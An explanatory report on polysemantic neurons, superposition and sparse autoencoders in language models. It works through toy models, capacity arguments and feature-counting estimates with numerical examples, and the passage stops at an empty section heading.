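# Polysemanticity in sparse autoencoder features, and how the interpretable share changes with dictionary size

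## What do polysemanticity, superposition and sparse autoencoder mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. Researchers call the parts features and hope that each one stands for a single concept, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Many individual neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers built SAEs to get units that are more often monosemantic, which means that they respond to one coherent concept. The share of SAE features that are monosemantic has to be measured, and it depends on the model, the size of the SAE and the way of judging.

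### Neurons and activation vectors

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. Each number is the activation of one neuron, so a layer of d neurons produces d numbers, called the activation vector. This vector is a point in a d-dimensional space with one axis per neuron, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls activation space. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation vector for each token at each layer.

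Researchers mostly train SAEs at two places inside a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. One is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which takes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and takes weighted sums of the results. The function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function's outputs are neurons in the ordinary sense.

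The other place is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. No nonlinear function acts on the stream's axes one at a time, so Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, see little reason to expect anything meaningful to line up with them.

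### Polysemanticity and superposition are different claims

The usual example of a polysemantic neuron comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. One neuron in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity in this sense is a property of a single unit. To check for it, someone collects the inputs that activate the unit and judges whether they are related.

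Superposition is a property of a whole representation, and it needs an assumption before it can even be stated. Suppose the network represents properties of its input, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog", as directions in activation space, so that the activation vector moves along a fixed direction whenever the property is present. Each such property is an underlying feature, and the activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of their directions:

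$$x \approx \sum_j a_j\, g_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the direction of underlying feature j and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. The network uses superposition if it represents more underlying features than the space has dimensions. A d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions then have to overlap. This works only because few features are present at once.

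Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and a layer with two neurons is enough to show this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with two features that lie exactly on the two neuron axes. If the features are French and dogs, one neuron fires for French and the other for dogs, so both are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves French to (0.71, 0.71) and dogs to (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now rises for French and falls for dogs, while the second rises for both, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back recovers the original features with nothing lost.

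If five features share the same plane instead, spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31. Reading "French" along its own direction then also picks up nearly a third of the strength of a neighbouring feature. With only two neurons, no rotation can give each of the five features its own neuron. This is superposition, provided the features' values can still be recovered despite the overlap. Shi and colleagues' definition requires that every feature in the set overlap with another one and that a single decoder be able to read all their values back to within a stated tolerance.

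Superposition implies polysemanticity, but not the reverse. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron has to respond to more than one of them. But a neuron may also be polysemantic only because the features don't line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though superposition plays no part in this model.

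*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, generalising the rotation case to treat polysemantic neurons as a plain consequence of the freedom to change coordinates. That seems a natural reading for the residual stream. It is less clear that this explanation is enough for MLP layers, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and, as the same paper acknowledges, pushes meaning somewhat towards individual neurons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists neuron polysemanticity among the field's foundational concepts and superposition among its core hypotheses. This classification is right because anyone can observe a polysemantic neuron, while superposition is one explanation for it, and researchers still dispute how much it explains.

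### Underlying features and learned features

The word "feature" also has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them causes problems. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish them in their notation. They suppose that the activation vectors come from unknown "ground truth" directions inside the network, which are the underlying features in the sum above. They then train an SAE to find its own dictionary of directions, whose units are the learned features. They hope that every underlying feature has a learned feature that closely matches it.

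Nobody has a list of the underlying features of a real language model, so we can't directly check whether a sparse autoencoder's features match them. Such a list may not exist. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Much of the early work uses "feature" for both underlying features and learned directions. Lieberum and colleagues note this in a footnote and call the learned directions "latents" to avoid confusion, as does newer work such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026). Calling an underlying feature polysemantic is close to a contradiction, since an underlying feature is one property by definition, but a polysemantic learned feature is an ordinary finding. Likewise, the number in a headline about millions of features found in a model is the dictionary size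 that researchers chose before training. *Gemma Scope*, by Lieberum and colleagues, contains more than 30 million learned features in total, and they expect many of these to overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has one hidden layer. It takes an activation vector x with d entries, turns it into a longer vector f with m entries, and tries to rebuild x from f:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

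$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder, which computes one number for each learned feature and uses the ReLU to set negative numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of those directions, each weighted by its entry in f, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. Apart from the constant, this has the same form as the sum over underlying features, which is why researchers expect the method to find those features. Some details vary between papers. Bricken and colleagues subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from x before encoding, and Cunningham and colleagues use the transpose of the decoder matrix as the encoder matrix.

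Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a very large number of activation vectors (8 billion in Bricken's case):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the entries of f (the L1 norm) times a number λ that the researcher picks. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything, and that the penalty makes it use few active features per token. A larger λ increases sparsity but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

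Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of f and stretching the decoder's columns to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*). Researchers usually prevent this by holding every column of the decoder to length one.

That loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It does not measure whether the features mean anything, so monosemantic features are a by-product that researchers hope for. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number, like the test loss in ordinary machine learning, that they could use to judge whether an SAE was working. They did not find a satisfactory one, so they combined several signals, including inspection by hand. They also deliberately chose a fairly weak method, because a stronger algorithm might find structure that the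 network itself cannot extract, whereas an SAE has about the same architecture as an MLP layer.

### One reconstruction by hand

Take a layer with two neurons and an SAE with four learned features, named after the four things that Bricken's neuron responds to. The numbers are invented and each direction has length one:

- academic citations: (1, 0)
- Korean text: (0.6, 0.8)
- HTTP requests: (−0.8, 0.6)
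- English dialogue: (0, −1)

The first neuron is positive for both citations and Korean text, and the second is positive for both Korean text and HTTP requests. A Korean token with strength 5 gives the activation vector 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If the encoder uses the same four directions and all its constants are zero, it takes the inner product of (3, 4) with each direction and gets 3, 5, 0 and −4.

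The ReLU removes only the −4. That leaves f = (3, 5, 0, 0) and a reconstruction of 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4), with a squared error of 9. The citations feature is active on Korean text only because its direction overlaps with the Korean feature's. Setting the encoder's constant to −3 for every feature reduces the citations feature to 0, but also cuts the Korean feature from 5 to 2. The reconstruction becomes (1.2, 1.6), and the squared error is again 9, now because the Korean feature is too weak.

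A trained encoder can do better than this hand-made one, because training pushes it towards the f with the lowest loss. With λ = 1, the desired answer, f = (0, 5, 0, 0), rebuilds (3, 4) exactly and has a loss of 0 + 5 = 5. A mixture of citations at 8.33 and HTTP requests at 6.67 also rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, but its loss is 15, so the penalty does steer the SAE towards the single Korean feature. However, the loss is lower still when the Korean feature is turned down to 4.5, which adds only 0.25 of squared error and reduces the penalty by 0.5. The total of 4.75 is the lowest loss possible with these four directions. This is the shrinkage that researchers complain about in L1-trained SAEs, where every active feature comes out a little too weak.

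### Four ways to enforce sparsity

Most later designs are meant to separate choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are. The table shows the results of applying the four common rules to the encoder's output above, (3, 5, 0, −4).

| Rule | How it keeps few features active | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Zeroes negative values; training penalises the sum of the rest | (3, 5, 0, 0), or (0, 2, 0, 0) with a constant of −3 |
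| TopK | Keeps the k largest values for each token | (0, 5, 0, 0) for k = 1 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens | Depends on the other tokens in the batch |
| JumpReLU | Zeroes every value below a learned threshold, one per feature; training penalises the number of active features | (0, 5, 0, 0) for thresholds of 4 |

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK at OpenAI on activations from GPT-4. It needs no penalty at all, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly. The price is that every token gets the same number, however much or little there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed that, and saw their SAE activate a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. (After training they swap the batch rule for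 a fixed threshold, so that the result for one token no longer depends on its neighbours in the batch.)

JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also lets the number of active features vary, but researchers have to search for the penalty that produces the average they want. Bussmann and colleagues complain that this has led people to compare SAEs with noticeably different sparsity. This problem can also affect comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes if their sparsity differs too.

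A fifth variant, the Matryoshka SAE, changes the reconstruction objective and can be combined with the activation rules in the table. Its first few thousand learned features are trained to reconstruct the activation on their own, as is a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. According to *SynthSAEBench*, this favors placing common, general concepts in the early positions.

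### Dictionary size, expansion factor, L0 and dead features

The dictionary size, or width, of an SAE is m, the number of learned features. The expansion factor is m divided by d, the dimension of the activations. The example above has a dictionary size of 4 and an expansion factor of 2. L0 is the number of learned features active on a token, averaged over tokens. The Korean token had 2 active features under the plain ReLU and 1 under TopK.

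A dead feature is a learned feature that never or almost never activates. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their test runs were dead. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of the 34 million learned features were alive. They reduced the dead fraction to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by using a special initialisation and an extra loss term.

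Some recent SAEs still have many features that never fire on the evaluation data. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, at an L0 of about 19. The share of learned features that fire falls from 62.2% in a dictionary of 4,096 to 40.9% at 16,384 and 22.0% at 65,536, although the number that fire rises from about 2,500 to about 14,400. Some of the features that don't fire may just be rare, since a feature for an obscure topic needs a lot of text before it is likely to fire.

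The interpretable share is the fraction of learned features that pass a stated test of interpretability, and it depends heavily on whether dead features are counted. If, for example, 90% of the live features in the largest of those three dictionaries passed, the share would be 90% without the dead features and about 20% with them. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about larger dictionaries.

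The expansion factor for a given dictionary size also depends on how many dimensions the activations have. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 (1×) to 131,072 (256×) learned features on an MLP layer with 512 neurons. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), so 131,072 learned features would be an expansion of only about 57× there.

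| Place in the model | Dimension | Dictionary size at 8× | Expansion factor at 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer of a one-layer transformer | 512 | 4,096 | 256× |
| Residual stream of Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 8,192 | 128× |
| Residual stream of Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 18,432 | 57× |

Matching the expansion ratio doesn't make two SAEs equivalent either. An expansion of 8× gives both SAEs eight learned features per dimension, but the dictionary's size relative to the number of underlying features ought to matter instead, and no one knows that number. There is no reason for it to grow in proportion to the dimension. Bricken and colleagues picked a one-layer model partly because they expected it to have fewer "true features", few enough that a small dictionary might cover them all. The residual stream of a deep model, by contrast, carries the accumulated output of many layers. Gao and colleagues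 found that, with the number of active features held fixed, larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. So 8× could be more than enough for the 512-neuron layer and too small for Gemma-2-2B.

The public release *Gemma Scope* offers dictionaries of 16,384 to about a million learned features for Gemma-2-2B, or expansion factors of roughly 7× to 455×. For Gemma Scope 2, its successor, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists the same nominal widths of 16k and 262k across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so one dictionary size there corresponds to several expansion factors.

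An interpretable share therefore means little unless it is reported with the model, the place in the model where the SAE was applied, the dictionary size, the L0 and how dead features were counted. It also requires a way to judge whether a feature is interpretable. With these specified, one can ask how many of the learned features have a single meaning, and whether a larger dictionary increases their share.

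## How can a network represent more features than it has dimensions?

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, but the overlap causes errors when the network reads a feature back. If features rarely occur together, these errors are also rare, and the benefit of the extra features may outweigh them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks and artificial data whose underlying features they knew exactly.

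### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into d numbers, with d smaller than n, and then rebuild the originals:

$$h = Wx$$

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the d-dimensional space. To read the feature back, the second line takes the inner product of h with that same direction, adds a constant $b_i$ and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how much each feature matters:

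$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The researchers set the importance $I_i$ of each feature by hand. Their model is trained to compress a long sparse vector into a short one and then recover it, which is roughly the reverse of what an SAE does.

Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. However sparse the data, the network does best by giving the d most important features perpendicular directions and dropping the others. The ReLU can make superposition useful because it removes some of the interference between features. If only one feature is present and another feature's direction points away from it, the second feature's output is negative before the ReLU, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. A slightly negative $b_i$ also removes small positive errors.

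Elhage and colleagues tested this with 20 features in 5 dimensions. On dense data, the networks with and without the ReLU both kept only the top five features. As the data became sparser, the less important features entered superposition first, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition.

### Five features in two dimensions

When a model has two dimensions for five features, the number it represents depends on how sparse the features are. On dense data, it represents only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four as two opposite pairs and leaves out the least important. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions spaced like the points of a pentagon.

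Neighbouring directions again have an inner product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and directions two places apart, at 144°, have one of −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, and b is zero. The output is 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The other two features get −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. Setting b to −0.31 would remove both false outputs but would also lower feature 1 to 0.69. Longer direction vectors can restore feature 1 to full strength, but any feature weaker than about 0.31 then has an output of zero.

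Interference is much worse when two features are present at once. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, with b at zero again. They point away from each other, so each gives an output of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the strongest output is for a feature that is absent. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are present on only 8% of inputs, so the pentagon is still worthwhile. At 50% sparsity, that share would be 81%.

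To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. In a pentagon of length-one directions, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 2/5. The five dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available. A feature with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and a feature the network leaves out has 0.

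Larger toy models have a similar geometry. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities cluster at a few fractions, including 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs) and 2/5 (pentagons). The features form small groups in perpendicular subspaces, so the groups don't interfere with each other. These features are all independent and alike, but when the researchers made some features occur together, the network tended to give those features perpendicular directions, and it put features that never occur together opposite each other. The researchers suspect the neat shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model, and they are more confident that superposition itself carries over to real networks.

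### When does a feature get its own dimension?

A network can leave a feature out, store it in superposition or give it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues found sharp boundaries between these outcomes and call the transition a phase change. A model with two features and one dimension is enough to show why the boundaries are sharp.

Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Setting W = (1, 0) keeps the first feature perfectly and outputs the average value for the second. The loss is then I times the second feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). Setting W = (1, −1) stores the features in opposite directions. With b at zero, the reconstruction is exact unless both features are present, in which case each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The average square of that error is 1/6, so the loss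 is p²(1 + I)/6.

If the second feature is no more important than the first, superposition has the lower loss when

$$p < \frac{4I}{5I + 2}$$

For equally important features, the boundary is at p = 57%. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, superposition gives the lowest loss below 16%, and above that the network does best by representing only the first feature. If the second feature is ten times as important, the boundary is also at 16%, but above it the network does best by representing only the second feature. Each arrangement's loss varies smoothly with p, but the best arrangement changes suddenly where two losses cross.

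Real training isn't limited to these arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for two features in one dimension, without the constants b. He found that the best weights sometimes change gradually from one arrangement to another, so not all the boundaries are sharp, even in this smallest case. He also found a solution with both weights near 0.71, when both features are important and not very sparse.

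### Capacity as a budget

An economic argument leads to the same outcomes. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget that training divides among the features. The capacity of feature i is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

This equals the dimensionality above, with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features sum to at most $d$.

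At the lowest loss, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. Otherwise, moving some capacity from one feature to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that common level when its capacity reaches 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit starts below that level. This argument assumes only that extra capacity never hurts and that every division of the capacity budget can be achieved by some choice of W.

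Sharing also needs diminishing returns. If each extra bit of capacity were worth more than the last, it would be better to complete one feature than to half-represent two, and there would be no superposition. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Whether returns diminish there depends on the features' kurtosis κ, which is high for quantities that are usually near zero and occasionally very large. It is 3 for a normal distribution. At 3 or below, the d most important features get a dimension each and the others get nothing. Above 3, a feature shares dimensions if its importance v falls in the range

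$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa - 1} < v < \lambda$$

where λ is a threshold that depends on the size of the budget. A feature that is absent 99% of the time, and otherwise equals plus or minus some fixed value, has a kurtosis of 100. The range then starts at about 2% of λ, so even a feature of quite low importance gets some capacity. At a kurtosis of 5 it starts at 50%.

A feature that is important enough still gets its own dimension. With six features in three dimensions, five of them equally important, the sixth always gets its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others. In general, this threshold is (n − 1)/(d − 1) for n features in d dimensions, which is large when there are many more features than dimensions.

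### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

These toy models don't show how many features could fit into a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. One common argument is based on the number of nearly perpendicular directions the layer can hold. If overlaps up to some small ε are acceptable, that number grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this.

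The exponential bound is weak for small ε because ε is in the exponent. A standard argument with random directions guarantees about exp(dε²/4) directions with all overlaps below ε. For d = 512, that is about 100,000 directions at ε = 0.3 and 167 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 it is fewer than four, which is useless because 512 perpendicular directions are available anyway.

Careful arrangements can do better than random ones, but only up to a point. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a result called the Welch bound. For n directions of length one in d dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

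$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

For n much larger than d this is close to 1/√d, or 0.044 in 512 dimensions.

The argument shows that the directions exist, but it covers only pairs of directions, and the small overlaps add up when many features are present together. With 20 features present at strength 1 and random overlaps of about 0.044, the reading for an absent feature is typically about 0.2 above or below zero. Among 12,000 absent features, a few will read close to 0.8, while some of the 20 present ones will read only about 0.65, so no single cutoff would separate the two groups.

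### Counting features that can be recovered

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements, does account for many features being present together. In various settings, recovering any list of n numbers with at most k nonzero entries takes about k ln(n/k) measurements, times a constant. If d is the number of measurements and C the constant, then solving d = Ck ln(n/k) for n gives

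$$n = k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d}{Ck}\right)$$

Take a layer with d = 512, k = 20 features present at once and an assumed C of 4. The exponent is 512/80 = 6.4, and n = 20 × 602, so about 12,000 features fit, or 23 per dimension. But nobody knows k for a real language model. (An SAE's L0 is no substitute, since the researcher controls it through the training settings.) The theorem that Elhage and colleagues use doesn't fix C either, and the estimate is extremely sensitive to both:

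| Features present at once (k) | C = 2 | C = 4 | C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 trillion | 3.6 million | 6,000 |
| 20 | 7.2 million | 12,000 | 490 |
| 40 | 24,000 | 980 | 200 |

A value below 512 means that superposition brings no benefit, since the layer could store 512 features without overlap. Doubling or halving one uncertain number changes the answer from 12,000 to millions or to a value below 512, so this formula can't be used to estimate how many features a real model has.

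The exponential growth also depends on holding k fixed. Doubling d to 1,024 with k still at 20 raises the estimate from 12,000 to 7.2 million. But if each feature appears as often as before, having more features means more are present at once, so k doubles along with n and the estimate rises only to 24,000. Elhage and colleagues make this point about their own model, where the number of features grows in proportion to d when sparsity is fixed.

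Compressed sensing guarantees recovery only for suitable directions and with a suitable algorithm, which usually solves an optimisation problem for each input. A network layer has only one linear step and a ReLU, so the formula is better read as an upper limit on what the layer can recover. The formula also doesn't imply that training would use all the available space.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied training in a large version of the toy model with n = 10,000 features, of which k = 50 were present at once on average. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with clear directions and a group with almost none, even though all the features were equally common and equally important. The first group always had more features than the network had dimensions, and it grew smoothly with the network's width until it included every feature. The width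 needed to include every feature is proportional to k ln(n/k) when k is large but much smaller than n.

This is the compressed-sensing formula again, but derived by comparing two losses. Leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any width, while the loss from interference when it is included shrinks as the network gets wider. Representing every feature becomes worthwhile when the two losses are about equal. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the network gave directions to the common ones first and needed more width to represent all the features.

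### Computing with features in superposition

Besides storing features and reading them back, a real layer has to compute new features from old ones, for instance by checking whether a text is both in French and a question. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can do this in superposition to some extent. They trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, a task that takes two neurons per feature without superposition. On dense data each neuron served a single feature, and on very sparse data all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

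*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit construction for a harder task: computing the logical AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In the paper's construction, each neuron reads from a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. The average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both features in a pair indicates whether that pair is present. Few features are present at once, so other features rarely disturb the average.

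Ignoring logarithmic factors, the abstract gives the number of neurons as m^(2/3) when the inputs are themselves in superposition, while a theorem in the body gives √m. Both are far below the number of pairs. But these are growth rates for large m with unknown constants, so we can't use them to work out what 512 neurons could do. The construction also needs cleaner inputs than storage does. Each feature's reading has to be close to 0 or 1 on every input. If a cutoff only separates the cases where the feature is present from those where it is absent, even an extra layer of neurons may be unable to compute the AND.

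The number of features a layer can compute is also limited, and this limit is much lower than the one for storage. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for tasks such as computing pairwise ANDs, a layer of d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. There are so many possible sets of F pairwise ANDs that specifying one takes about F log F bits, which the network's parameters have to hold. A layer with d neurons has only about d² parameters, which limits F. The limit holds even if the network is allowed to make some mistakes.

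For 512 neurons, d²/ln d is about 42,000 before the unknown constant. Doubling the width multiplies this by 3.6, whereas it multiplied the storage estimate with fixed k by 600. Adler and Shavit also describe a network for pairwise ANDs that comes close to their limit, so the limit is nearly tight for that task. A real model's features may follow regular patterns that take fewer bits to specify, in which case the counting argument would allow more of them. Still, the limit is a good reason to be cautious about exponential estimates for features that a layer has to compute itself.

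### Evidence from real language models

These results all concern artificial data or idealised tasks, but Liu and colleagues also compared a toy model with real language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, which had about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They controlled the amount of superposition in the toy model by adjusting a training setting called weight decay. With little superposition, how the loss fell with width d depended on how common the features were. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlap between directions falls as 1/d.

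For the real models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the last matrix of a language model, which has one row of d numbers for each token. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They conclude that language models operate in strong superposition and that this is an important reason why larger models perform better.

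This evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The output head's rows for more than fifty thousand tokens can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions, so some must overlap unless most are zero. Random directions in d dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the measured overlaps show that the rows are well spread, but not that training has optimised their arrangement. The loss could also fall at that rate for other reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers contribute to the loss in a way they did not model, and they mention an earlier theory that also predicts a 1/d law, from averaging over many noisy parameters. Finally, output tokens are not the concepts that researchers look for with SAEs, so the output head could be full of overlapping directions whether or not features such as "written in French" overlap inside the model.

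## Is superposition the reason neurons look polysemantic?

Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, but nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real networks it causes. Even so, many researchers treated it as the main cause for several years. Since October 2026 they have argued over whether that was a mistake and whether most neurons in modern language models are polysemantic.

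### Why researchers settled on superposition

Neuroscientists discussed polysemantic neurons in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton was discussing their possible causes in artificial networks by the early 1980s, according to the blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The post also cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 different patterns per neuron in a language model.

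The example people remember is InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. The original description, quoted in the essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also lists cat legs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls a second piece of evidence from the same model, a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" across neurons already used for something else, so that later neurons could recover it. This fits the theory well, since a network can overlap two features with little harm if they rarely occur together.

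For language models, the evidence was mostly that neurons were hard to explain. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other passages, some strongly activating and some random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance. Cammarata calls this the study's most generous measure.

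Olah later wrote in an Anthropic research update that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. But a low explanation score isn't specific evidence of superposition, because a neuron also scores badly if GPT-4 explains it poorly or if it has one meaning that is hard to put into a sentence.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

In Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron model, firing for two of the four mutually exclusive features gives a lower loss than firing for one, so training can favour a polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible. The same calculation extends to n equally common features, each with its own next token. A neuron that fires for k of them has a loss of

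$$L(k) = \frac{k}{n}\ln k + \frac{n-k}{n}\ln(n-k)$$

The loss is lowest when k is half of n. With 100 features, the loss is 4.55 if the neuron fires for one feature and 3.91 if it fires for 50, so the neuron with the lowest loss is extremely polysemantic. Nothing downstream could recover the 50 features from it, and superposition requires that they be recoverable.

The formula doesn't depend on which features share the neuron, so the grouping in this example is arbitrary. The grouping matters once some features have something in common. Call the four features A, B, C and D, and suppose the same token follows both A and B half of the time, while each is followed by its own token the other half. A neuron that fires for A and B now gives a loss of 0.87, compared with 1.04 for one that fires for A and C. Training therefore favours the neuron that groups the related features, and someone looking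 at its top activations might well find a common theme.

Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. *Incidental Polysemanticity* (Lecomte and colleagues) distinguishes "necessary polysemanticity", where the network has too few neurons for its features, from a kind that appears even when there are plenty. Neurons start training with random weights, so two features may happen to start with stronger connections to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both connections. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so the expected number of shared pairs would be about five. Reducing that number to one would take roughly 5,000 neurons, or fifty per feature.

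The 45-degree rotation from the start of this report is another way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, and the post on superposition and polysemanticity describes two more. First, a network might represent features nonlinearly. For example, one neuron could output 1 for French, 2 for a question and 3 for a question in French. The neuron responds to two unrelated properties, but neither has its own direction, so no directions can overlap. Second, the network's computation might not divide into features at all, in which case even the best tools would not find the neuron's "real" features.

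Adding neurons should reduce superposition and make chance collisions rarer, but it doesn't address polysemanticity caused by a rotation, since features can be misaligned with the neurons at any width.

### Recursive generalization

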